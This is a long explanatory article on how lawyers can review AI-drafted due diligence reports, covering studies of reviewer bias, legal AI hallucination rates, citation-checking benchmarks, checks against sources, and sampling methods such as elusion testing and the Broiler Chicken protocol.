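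A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out their own controls for them. The main text also defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which hardly describes a report on change-of-control clauses. The guidance isn't binding, even for the large banks it is mainly written for. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the regulators intend to ask for public input on AI models, including generative ones. For now, a bank or law firm that promises "effective challenge" of an AI-drafted report is borrowing an idea, and no regulator has said what that requires for such reports.

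It is still a good idea, though the 2011 version suits due diligence better. The three Chicago partners had expertise and standing, and none of them had drafted the passages in question, so on paper they meet the 2026 description about as well as any reviewers could. But they lacked a reason to open the cases, which the 2011 version lists under incentives.

### The drafter or someone else

The lawyer who ran the AI review of the data room knows things that no later reader will know, such as which scans came out badly and which instructions the system misunderstood, and so can do a first pass with the least effort. Someone else should then challenge the AI's answers, because the first lawyer chose the instructions, has probably told a partner that the work is nearly done, and is subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes.

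The drafter should then brief that person. In Chicago, the judge faulted the drafting partner for passing on authorities she had not confirmed "without notifying anyone to read the cases". In the deal, one page would be enough to state which parts the AI wrote, which contracts it had trouble with, and which statements the drafter has already checked against their sources. Without the list of checked statements, a challenger may assume that the drafter checked everything, as the partners seem to have assumed.

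### Does it matter what reviewers think they are reading?

If the handover page says that an AI wrote the report, the reviewer might read it more suspiciously or might defer to it. Two randomised experiments are relevant, though news coverage has misrepresented one of them.

In that experiment, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group gave human resources and finance managers five documents and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The documents contained seeded errors, known mistakes that the researchers had planted so that they could count how many each manager caught. Every manager saw the same drafts for their field. Some learned that an AI tool had produced them, some that "ALEX-3, an AI employee" they supervised had done so, and some that the author was a human employee. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered this design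 in January, before the trial began. The team surveyed 1,261 managers and ended up with 813 usable responses, as Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

On average, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference. The effect reported in headlines appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of the sample. In that group, managers who believed an AI employee had done the work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had done it, according to *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, HCAMag's article on the team's July 2026 paper.

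Much of the coverage leaves out that restriction. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that people who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors, under a headline that calls human workers "sloppier and lazier". The Boston Consulting Group's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), gives a fall of 18% among "managers". Neither mentions that the finding applies only to a subgroup. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) states the restriction correctly.

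The subgroup result is also less certain than the size of the study suggests. If 23% of the 813 usable responses came from such companies, about 187 managers were split across three labels, and the 16% comes from comparing two of those labels, or roughly 125 people. The researchers balanced their groups by field, by how often managers review others' work and by how often they use AI, but the registration doesn't list organisation charts among those factors. Companies that put AI agents on the chart may also differ from others in many ways, so the experiment can't show that the chart itself makes managers careless. I would treat the result as plausible but unconfirmed until it is repeated.

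In the second experiment, the label had an effect across a whole group of experts, though only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. The teachers also received a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the 5 too lenient. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

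When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to this distance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Their headline figure of 22% is the adjusted 0.30 divided by 1.39, but the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, they found no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the same size.

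The label may be a smaller problem than starting from someone else's answer. The original mark was 3 points off, and teachers who had the answer key still ended up 1.39 points off when they believed a colleague had made the mistake. Seeing that mark first seems to have pulled them towards it, whoever they thought had given it. The teachers were answering a survey about one exercise, with nothing at stake for a real student, and lawyers reading contracts for a client may well do better. But the result is a reason to have the reviewer read the clause and note what it means before looking at the AI's version.

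Neither experiment gives the buyer's lawyers a reason to hide that an AI drafted the report, and the Chicago partners would have been better off knowing. The handover page should call the system a tool and name the lawyer who is responsible for its work. Wiles similarly advises in HCAMag that every AI agent should have a human owner who is responsible when it gets something wrong.

### Juniors, specialists and the urge to rewrite

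Seniority is a poor guide to who will catch an error. The Chicago partners were senior, and the specialists in *DeepFact* were often wrong in their own fields. In the Greek experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology, but had no detectable effect on the rest. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain, but the result does not suggest that the best-qualified people are immune.

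A better approach is to match the reviewer to the statement. A junior with enough time can check an expiry date as well as a partner can, and costs less. A statement about what three amendments did to a termination right needs someone who has negotiated such clauses, because a junior could read the contract and all three amendments and still miss the problem. A junior also has less influence, and so needs a guaranteed way to get a finding considered when it contradicts a conclusion that a partner has already described to the client.

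Experts and juniors alike may also make good work worse. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks, either alone or with one of thirteen AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Merali also had them grade what the models produced without any human help on the analytical and writing tasks, which gives this comparison:

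| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| People with AI, whichever model they had | about 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |

People using the weaker models got higher grades than those models did alone, but with the strongest models they did worse than the model alone. Training a model with ten times the computing power raised its solo grade by about half a point but did not raise the grade of the people using it.

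So human involvement removed much of the gain from better models. A model that scores 6 alone is 2.5 points above an unaided person, while people working with AI were only about 0.8 points above, a third of the model's lead. With a model that scores 5, they kept a little over half of its lead.

Merali describes this as people actively degrading strong output, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Participants had a task and a chatbot they could use as much or as little as they liked, not a finished draft to review, so many may never have seen the answer that scored 6. Scoring a 5 doubled their pay, and they had no reason to aim higher. With only thirteen models, the flat line for people using AI is also a rough estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that review makes AI reports worse.

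It does suggest an easy precaution, which is to keep finding errors separate from rewriting. If reviewers of the diligence report can change its wording, they may replace a correct statement with a worse one, and nobody will check the replacement. They should record what is wrong and which clause shows it, and leave the text alone until someone has confirmed the finding.

### One reader or two

Whether a second reader helps depends on who that reader is. Ten of the 30 top-tier statements might each draw on several documents, so that a reviewer needs an average of 20 minutes, instead of 5, to find an error. With the other inputs unchanged, Lijo's formula then gives a best checking time of about 54 minutes per statement. One reviewer who spends all 54 minutes misses 7% of the errors. Two reviewers who spend 27 minutes each, without consulting each other, each miss 26%. Together they miss 26%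 of 26%, which is also 7%, so on this model splitting the time between two people catches no more errors.

The answer changes if each reviewer has blind spots. Suppose a given lawyer would never notice 10% of errors, however long they looked. One reviewer with 54 minutes now misses 16% of errors. Two reviewers with 27 minutes each and unrelated blind spots miss 11%, for the same total time. If they share the same blind spots, because they trained together or know only the same kind of contract, they also miss 16%. The ten hard statements are therefore worth giving to two readers from different backgrounds, for example a finance lawyer and a commercial contracts lawyer. The lawyers do better to divide the remaining statements and give each one a single reader with enough time.

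Adding a second reader can also weaken the first reader's review. In the labelling experiment, managers who caught fewer errors in the AI employee's work were also more likely to ask for someone else to check it. Krass reports that 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it came at a cost. A reviewer in the deal should be able to ask for help, but should have to name the statement and the question they could not settle.

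### The assignment in writing

With the longer times for the ten hard statements, the total rises from about three working days to a little over three and a half. The lawyers might divide the work like this:

| Reviewer | Statements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An associate who did not run the AI review | 20 top-tier statements that one clause can settle | 20 minutes each, 6 hours 40 minutes in all |
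| A finance lawyer and a commercial contracts lawyer, separately | 10 top-tier statements that draw on several documents | 27 minutes each per statement, 4 hours 30 minutes per person |
| A junior associate | 90 middle-tier statements | 9 minutes each, 13 hours 30 minutes in all |

Each of these people should get a short written assignment under their own name. The associate's could read:

> You are the only person checking statements 1 to 20. An AI tool drafted them, and nobody has compared them with the contracts. Assume that at least one is wrong in a way that matters to the buyer. You have 20 minutes for each statement. Read the clause and note what it means before you read the statement. Report a finding if the contract contradicts the statement, does not support it, or contains a term that changes its meaning, but not for wording or style. For each finding, give the document, the clause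 and what is wrong, but do not edit the report. If you run out of time, mark the statement as unsettled, not correct. The partner who signs the report must answer each of your findings in writing before the statement goes to the buyer. We will record your confirmed findings and count them in your annual review. Your hours count in full whether or not you find anything.

The first sentence is there because of the Chicago case. An associate who knows that nobody else will open these contracts can't rely on a later layer of review. The instruction to assume an error may produce some false alarms, but each takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed error in the top tier was equivalent to 6,000 minutes in the earlier estimate.

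The promise of credit is meant for people like the junior lawyer in the earlier example, who lost only 100 minutes by missing an error and so did best by checking nothing. Suppose a confirmed finding also earns that lawyer reputation or pay worth ten hours. Finding an error then gains 690 minutes instead of 90, the threshold for checking falls from 5.6% to about 0.7%, and the lawyer does best by spending just under 10 minutes on each statement. That is only half the time the buyer needs, so the assignment also has to specify how long to spend.

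Credit can backfire if reviewers start reporting trivia to raise their count. A firm can remove most of that temptation by counting only findings that a second lawyer has confirmed and excluding wording and style. Paying reviewers for their hours whatever they find protects an associate who checks twenty statements and finds them all correct. None of the experiments here tested a written assignment of this kind, so the case for it rests on the Chicago failure and on reasoning about incentives. A firm that wants better evidence could give half its reviewers the assignment and the other half its usual instructions, plant the same errors in both groups' work, and compare how many each group catches.

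## Checking each statement against its source

One of the 90 middle-tier statements in the AI's report reads: "The supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice if control changes." The report cites clause 14.2 of a 2019 supply agreement, and the junior associate has nine minutes to check it. The check consists of five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the report quote it correctly?
3. Does the source support the statement?
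4. Is the source still in force?
5. Does it apply to these facts?

Asking the questions in this order saves time, because the later ones usually take longer and a single "no" is enough to send the statement back. But a reviewer can't infer the later answers from an earlier "yes".

The associate finds the 2019 agreement in the data room and opens clause 14.2. The clause contains the words quoted in the report, "ninety days' written notice", and lets the supplier terminate if control of the company changes, as the statement says. These checks take three minutes. A hurried reviewer then marks the statement correct without checking whether the clause is still in force.

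The statement is wrong. In 2022 the parties signed a two-page amendment that replaced clause 14.2 with a requirement that the company get the supplier's written consent before control changes. Under the old clause, the buyer could have closed the deal and, if the supplier gave notice, had 90 days to find another. Now someone has to ask the supplier before closing, and the supplier can refuse or demand payment. If the sale closes without consent, the company is in breach.

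The associate still has to find out whether the new clause applies to this sale. The buyer is acquiring the company's shares, but a subsidiary may have signed the supply agreement. If so, and if the amendment defines a change of control as a sale of the subsidiary's own shares, the deal may not need the supplier's consent. To settle that, the associate needs the definition in the contract and a chart of who owns what in the group, neither of which the AI cited.

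A tick beside the statement would not show which of these questions the associate asked, so it is better to write down an answer to each one, with the document and clause that support it.

### The same check on a court citation

Most of the evidence on this kind of checking comes from court filings, where the sources are earlier decisions. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists common AI mistakes and how to catch each one. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The table below adapts her list to the five questions and adds the equivalent step for a contract.

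| Question | How a court citation can fail | What settles it for a case | What settles it for a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The AI invented the case | A database lookup | Finding the signed document |
| Is the quotation right? | The words are not in the decision | A text search | A text search, or reading the scan |
| Does it support the statement? | The case is real but decided something else | Careful reading | Reading the clause with its definitions |
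| Is it in force? | A later court overturned it | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision | Searching for amendments, waivers and side letters |
| Does it apply? | The facts or the jurisdiction differ | A lawyer who knows the case | Comparing each condition with the deal |

For decades, lawyers have been able to use commercial citators to check whether a case is still good law. A data room doesn't come with an equivalent tool for contracts, so someone has to put each contract and its amendments in order before an associate can rely on a clause.

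*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority is real and supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and in the right court. Some proposed rules require less. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas may require people who sign court filings to confirm that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer could truthfully confirm this even if a higher court had since reversed the cited decision.

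### How often legal AI makes unsupported statements

Many legal AI tools first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This should help, because the model is given the source text. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight such systems. Each combined one of two search methods with one of four language models and answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code.

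The best system overall used GPT-5 with keyword search. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code. The worst rate for any system was 48%. Only 1.5% of the best system's individual claims on data protection were unsupported, and 1.2% of those on the civil code. Its data protection answers contained about 18 claims each, so an answer with errors typically had one or two unsupported claims among many supported ones, where they are easy to miss.

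The same system did worse on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, making an unsupported claim in 23% of answers on data protection and 34% on the civil code. Its civil code rate was no better than that of one of the systems built on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. Das and colleagues conclude that their main trends held up, and systems with GPT models still tended to do better. But a firm that had chosen the winner of the first test would have passed over a system using the older GPT-4, which had rates of only 4% and 8% on the new questions.

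Questions with a false premise were a particular problem. One asked how the data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't, and many systems answered as if it did. The buyer's lawyers could easily give their own AI a false premise too. If they ask "How much notice must the supplier give if control changes?", they presuppose a right to terminate, and the AI could find an answer in the 2019 agreement. Asking "What happens to this contract if control changes?" avoids that assumption, so the AI can take the amendment into account.

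These are the newest figures of their kind, but they are rough. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, stronger models have since replaced it, and none of the eight systems is a commercial product. Das and colleagues also give a stricter count that includes only claims the evidence contradicts. For the best system on the civil code, that count is 17% of answers, yet the count for all unsupported claims, which should include the contradicted ones, is only 8%. The two counts presumably used different reference texts.

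The most useful figure for the deal is the range of that one system's error rate per claim, which ran from 1.2% to 11.8% depending on the questions. In 240 statements, that would mean anywhere from 3 to 28 errors. The associate's nine minutes assumed a rate of 5%, which is within the range, but other rates in the range would justify a much shorter or longer check.

Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites this figure, but the products have changed since the tests, so it is out of date. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) gives the right numbers but wrongly describes them as the share of responses with fabricated citations. Magesh and colleagues counted all answers that were incorrect or that cited a source that did not support them.

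### How well AI finds bad citations

If AI makes these errors, perhaps it can also find them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this on 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of what a case had decided, and only 42 of those turned out to be right. The researchers sorted the errors into five types based on real court filings:

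| Error | How it looks | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The reference leads to no case | More than 80% |
| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | More than 80% |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the point | 53% |
| Altered quotation | One or two words differ from the original | 95% |
| Misrepresented content | The case is real but does not say what the brief claims | 83% |

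Liu and colleagues score each system by F1, which combines precision (here, the share of alarms that are real errors) with recall. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a system can't get a good score by flagging everything.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had the best F1 at 68.8%, with 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall. GPT-5, in a search system the researchers set up, had an F1 of 55.0%. Its recall was higher, at 84.4%, but its precision was 40.8%.

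Which of the two a law firm should prefer depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. In a batch with 100 bad citations, Claude Code would find about 63 and raise 20 false alarms, while GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise 122. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, GPT-5's extra ones would take roughly 510 minutes. At the 600 minutes assumed earlier for a missed middle-tier error, the 21 or 22 additional errors it catches would save almost 13,000 minutes. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the buyer's lawyers should give recall more weight. In practice, a larger proportion of the flags would be false alarms, because real documents contain far fewer errors than the test did.

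Misrepresented content is harder to detect than an invented case, which a system can catch when a search returns no result or a different case. Every search for a misrepresented case succeeds, so the system also has to find the relevant passage in a long decision, work out what the court held and detect that the brief claims something slightly different. In one planted example, the original sentence said that certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge. The altered version, which also sounds like something a court might say, was that no private policies could do so under Kansas law.

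Nearly all the models found over 80% of the invented cases, but the weaker ones found only about half of the altered quotations and misrepresentations. For GPT-5 the gap may be small. The systems did worst at detecting wrong page numbers, well below their results for misrepresented content, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error for all systems. The trouble with page numbers has less to do with reading ability than with access to the sources. Page numbers for many decisions are available only through the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis, and a fifth of the decisions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

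Gaps in a database can also make a correct citation look fake. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and often checked elsewhere first. The associate can make the same mistake in a data room. If the cited agreement isn't in the index, the AI may have invented it, or the seller may have uploaded it inside a larger scan with a vague file name.

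None of the five error types covers a source that is out of date or doesn't fit the facts, so the statement about the supplier would pass every test in the benchmark. The agreement exists, the quotation is exact, the clause number is right, and the report's description of clause 14.2 was once correct.

### What the database of court cases can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. People often turn to it for a single figure for how often legal AI fails. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers and that most of the rest involve people who represented themselves.

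Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of filings in which one could have occurred, and the database contains neither. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't write about. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) also points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. That number is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Bay Area counties, excluding debt collection cases. If AI use grows fast enough, the number of bad filings can rise even while the error rate falls.

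A falling count is just as hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing an order each time.

The database also can't rank tools by reliability. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the database's figures suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. That may well be true, but Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. Even if every entry named the tool, ChatGPT could appear most often simply because more people use it.

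Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. These percentages need the same caution, because invented citations are the easiest errors for an opponent to expose and so probably make up a larger share of caught errors than of all errors.

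### What lawyers check outside court

A due diligence report normally doesn't reach a judge, so its errors don't appear in any such database. In *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 lawyers who work outside litigation how they establish facts. These lawyers check who owns a company, whether anyone has sued it, and whether its contracts and financial documents are consistent. They compare what the client gives them with company registers, court databases and other third-party records, then interview executives and shareholders. Twelve of the lawyers called site visits critical in high-stakes work such as stock market listings.

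They also question the sources themselves. Thirteen said that even public disclosures may be curated to look good, and one warned that shareholders may hide that they hold shares for someone else. The AI report could match the seller's ownership chart exactly and still be wrong if the chart is wrong. For the few facts that could change the deal, the buyer's lawyers need a source that the seller didn't write.

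Fourteen of the lawyers also complained that public information is scattered across many platforms. One said that some platforms update late, so when a record is missing, it is impossible to tell whether it doesn't exist or hasn't appeared yet.

Most of the lawyers used AI for drafting and for learning about unfamiliar industries, but they did not trust it to confirm facts. One described comparing the AI's citation with the official text of a regulation. Tracing citations this way can take longer than doing the whole check by hand.

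They therefore asked for tools that give a source for every factual statement, such as a dated screenshot of the official register, and footnotes that open the full text. One wanted a tool that recognises whether a legal provision is still valid. Another suggested labels such as "credibility 99%" for information from an official website. That label could do harm, because it rates the website, and an AI can misread a reliable page.

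The researchers recruited all 18 participants through personal networks. Most seem to practise in China, judging by the registers they use, and thirteen had two years' experience or less. The counts are therefore weak evidence about lawyers in general, though many lawyers probably do want to click through to the original.

### A real clause that is wrong for the deal

David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract automation company, thinks invented cases are the easy problem because anyone who looks will eventually find them. He says in a *Law Gazette* article by Joanna Goodman that "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong" for the job is harder to spot. Goodman also quotes Alex Smith of the software company iManage, who points out that opponents in court tend to catch AI errors, while errors in a contract stay hidden until something goes wrong.

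This could happen with the supply agreement. Suppose the associate passes the statement about 90 days' notice, and the lawyers then ask the AI to protect the buyer against losing the supplier. It drafts a condition that lets the buyer withdraw if the supplier gives notice of termination before closing. Experienced lawyers have used this standard wording in many deals. But the agreement has not provided for such notice since the 2022 amendment. The supplier can simply refuse consent, and the condition would then not protect the buyer. The sale contract should have made closing conditional on the supplier's written consent.

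The drafted condition would match a template, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. Before starting, the associate needs the facts of the deal on one page: who is selling, exactly what is being sold, which company in the group signed each major contract, and when the sale closes. The associate can then write each requirement in a clause beside the relevant fact. For the supplier's consent right, "control of the contracting party changes" would go beside "buyer acquires the parent, not the subsidiary that signed". This makes the mismatch visible, and a more senior lawyer can decide whether the definition covers an indirect sale.

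This takes more legal judgement than the other steps, because "control" may mean half the votes in one contract and the power to appoint directors in another. If the associate can't say in a sentence why the clause applies to this sale, a specialist should take over checking the statement.

### What links do for a reviewer

Seven of the 18 lawyers in Han and colleagues' study stressed that AI tools should show where their information comes from. Links to sources do this and save time. If the report links to clause 14.2, the associate can confirm in seconds that the clause exists and is quoted correctly. By the earlier estimate, clause references halve the time it takes to find an error and shorten a middle-tier check from 9 minutes to 6.

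That estimate assumed that links speed up the search for every kind of error. But a link opens the passage that the AI relied on, and the 2022 amendment is in another file. Suppose a third of the errors can be found only in documents that the links don't open, and that finding those still takes 5 minutes on average. The same detection formula then gives these results:

| How the associate checks | Share of errors missed |
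|---|---|
| No links, 9 minutes | 17% |
| Links, 6 minutes, including a search for later documents | 16% |
| Links, 9 minutes, including a search for later documents | 7% |
| Links, 6 minutes, all on the linked clause | 39% |

The one-third figure is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. If the firm uses links only to shorten the check, it saves three minutes per statement and catches hardly any more errors. If it still spends nine minutes on each statement, it misses fewer than half as many errors as it would without links. An associate who treats the link as proof does far worse than one who had no links and had to search the folder.

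People are tempted to trust a linked statement because it looks as though someone has already checked it. One lawyer told Han and colleagues that false information from AI often appears logical and well supported until a search turns up no original text behind it. A working link removes that warning sign. The associate clicks, sees the expected words highlighted, and has little reason to keep looking.

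The lawyers can reduce the risk by having the link open the whole contract family instead of one highlighted clause, with the 2019 agreement, the 2022 amendment and any side letters in one list, ordered by date. They could also require the AI to name the latest document that affects each clause or, if it finds none, to list the folders it searched. The associate would still have to check that answer, but the amendment would at least be on the screen.

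## Finding what the AI left out

Checking statements against their sources would never lead the lawyers to the 11 contracts that the AI failed to flag, and neither would reading all 60 flagged contracts. If every flag is right, the AI's recall, meaning the share it found of all the contracts with the clause, is 100% if it missed none, about 85% if it missed 11 and 50% if it missed 60. The lawyers can't tell which case they are in by reading the 60 flagged contracts, because those are the same in all three.

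Some lawyers are reassured by checking AI answers against the source text. *How AI-Enabled Legal Teams Are Transforming M&A Due Diligence and Contract Review* (Webb, 2026) describes using AI to find the important obligations in hundreds of agreements. Webb could click from each answer to the provision behind it, and credits this with making the results reasonably accurate. But if the tool missed an obligation, there was no answer to check.

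Researchers who use AI to screen papers for literature reviews have the same problem. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) points out that wrongly rejecting a paper is worse than wrongly including one, because the rejected paper may never be found again, while the extra one only wastes some reading time. The same is true of documents in due diligence. In 46 of the study's 54 tests, the AI missed more than half of the relevant papers, but the models were small and are now old, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

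To find omissions, lawyers can write down what they expect to see, reread some contracts without looking at the AI's answers, and look for documents the seller never uploaded.

### A list written before anyone reads the report

A senior lawyer and someone who knows the company's industry can draw up the list in an hour or two. They would use the company's accounts, its customer ledger, its website and their own experience of similar deals. Lenders usually insist on a change-of-control clause, for example, so an unflagged loan agreement would be suspicious. Part of the finished list might look like this:

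| Expected item | Reason to expect it | What the lawyers find | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the largest customer | It brings in a fifth of revenue | In the data room but not flagged | Read it with all its amendments |
| Bank loan agreement | The accounts show a loan | Flagged | Check the AI's statements about it as planned |
| Lease of the main warehouse | The website gives the address | In the data room but not flagged | Read it with all its amendments |
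| Joint venture agreement | A press release announced it | Not in the data room | Ask the seller for it |

Lawyers should list the contracts they expect to find before they open the AI's report. Greek teachers who saw someone else's mark before giving their own were pulled towards it. A lawyer who has just read a fluent report on 60 contracts will probably be influenced in the same way and find it harder to think of one the report left out.

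The list can only contain things someone thought of. Nobody would expect a change-of-control clause in an agreement for warehouse shelving, so the lawyers also need a method that doesn't depend on their expectations.

### Rereading contracts without the AI's answers

In a blind re-review, someone does part of the task again without seeing what the AI decided. The buyer's lawyers could have software pick 300 of the 1,140 unflagged contracts at random and shuffle them together with the 60 flagged ones. A lawyer who has not seen the report then reads each of the 360 contracts, with its amendments, and records whether it contains a change-of-control clause. At eight minutes each, that takes 48 hours. Mixing in the flagged contracts keeps the lawyer from assuming that none of the contracts has the clause, and it also tests the 60 flags.

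Suppose the reader finds no clause in any of the 300. If the AI missed 9 contracts, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 6.3%, calculated as for the partner's spot-check of 20. If it missed 10, the chance is 4.7%. At 95% confidence, the lawyers can therefore rule out 10 or more missed contracts, but not 9. If all 60 flags are right, recall may be as low as 60/69, or 87%.

The same calculation for other sample sizes shows what more reading would buy:

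| Unflagged contracts read, none with the clause | Missed contracts still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 53% |
| 150 | 21 | 74% |
| 300 | 9 | 87% |
| 600 | 4 | 94% |

The AI missed 11 contracts in this deal, so a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing none of them. The reader would most likely find about three, which is 1% of the sample. One percent of 1,140 is about 11 missed contracts, which gives a recall of about 84%. With only three finds, this estimate is imprecise, and the 95% range runs from 4 missed contracts (94% recall) to about 30 (67% recall).

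The lawyers should add the three contracts to the flagged list and look for what the contracts have in common. If all three are scanned leases, someone should read every scanned lease. Afterwards the lawyers need a fresh sample from the contracts nobody has reread. They used the first sample to decide what to fix, so they can't also use it to measure how well the fix worked.

Whatever the sample shows, the lawyers should read the largest contracts in full. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any particular contract, so it would probably leave out the one with the biggest customer. If 40 of the unflagged contracts are large enough to matter to the price, the lawyers could read those first and then draw the 300 from the remaining 1,100. A clean sample would still leave up to 9 possible misses, but all would be among the smaller contracts.

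### Sampling the discarded pile

The elusion test comes from litigation. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. With technology-assisted review, software sets aside a large pile of documents that no person reads, and the other side wants to know what is in it. The test checks a sample of that pile. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the court cited a 2013 glossary and explained that elusion is the fraction of the discarded documents that are relevant.

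In the deal, the AI found 85% of the clauses, although elusion is only about 1% (11 out of 1,140). People often misread such a figure as meaning that the AI found 99%. Elusion is the share of discarded contracts that have the clause, while recall is the share of contracts with the clause that the AI found. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives a starker example. In a collection of a million documents, 100,000 are responsive. The review selects 100,000, of which 55,000 are responsive. Elusion among the other 900,000 is 5%, yet recall is only 55%.

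Recall is also hard to measure when relevant documents are rare. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a team samples 1,500 discarded documents and finds 10 responsive ones. The recall estimate is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimated total number of responsive documents as known. Ahmadia and colleagues also explain that measuring recall to within five percentage points takes a sample of 385 responsive documents, not just any 385 documents, as is commonly believed. The buyer's data room has only about 71 contracts with the clause.

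Three of the five co-authors work at Relativity, which sells document review software, but these points are arithmetic and don't depend on whose software a firm uses.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

An elusion test samples only the documents that the software set aside, so it misses errors made by human reviewers. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 and reject 750,000, and the software sets aside the other four million unread. Based on a sample, the unread pile holds an estimated 80,000 responsive documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are responsive and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. True recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

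That example assumes that reviewers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents in their pile, and its author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Actual recall estimates can still differ widely. The article reports a 2024 study in which, in one instance, elusion sampling estimated recall at 94% and a fuller sample estimated it at 65%.

The fuller design comes from an order in a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, required each side to validate its review with 3,000 randomly chosen documents:

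| Where the documents come from | If software excluded some documents | If people reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review found responsive | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a person rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 | none |

The party combines the sampled documents into one set without showing where each came from or how anyone had labelled it. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000. The party estimates the number of responsive documents in each pile by multiplying the pile's size by the share of its sample that this lawyer found responsive. Recall is the estimate for the first pile divided by the sum of the estimates for all the piles.

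Gilbert applied the protocol to manual review as well, so neither method was assumed to be adequate. The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but does not treat any number as decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates, and the other side receives copies of the non-privileged ones.

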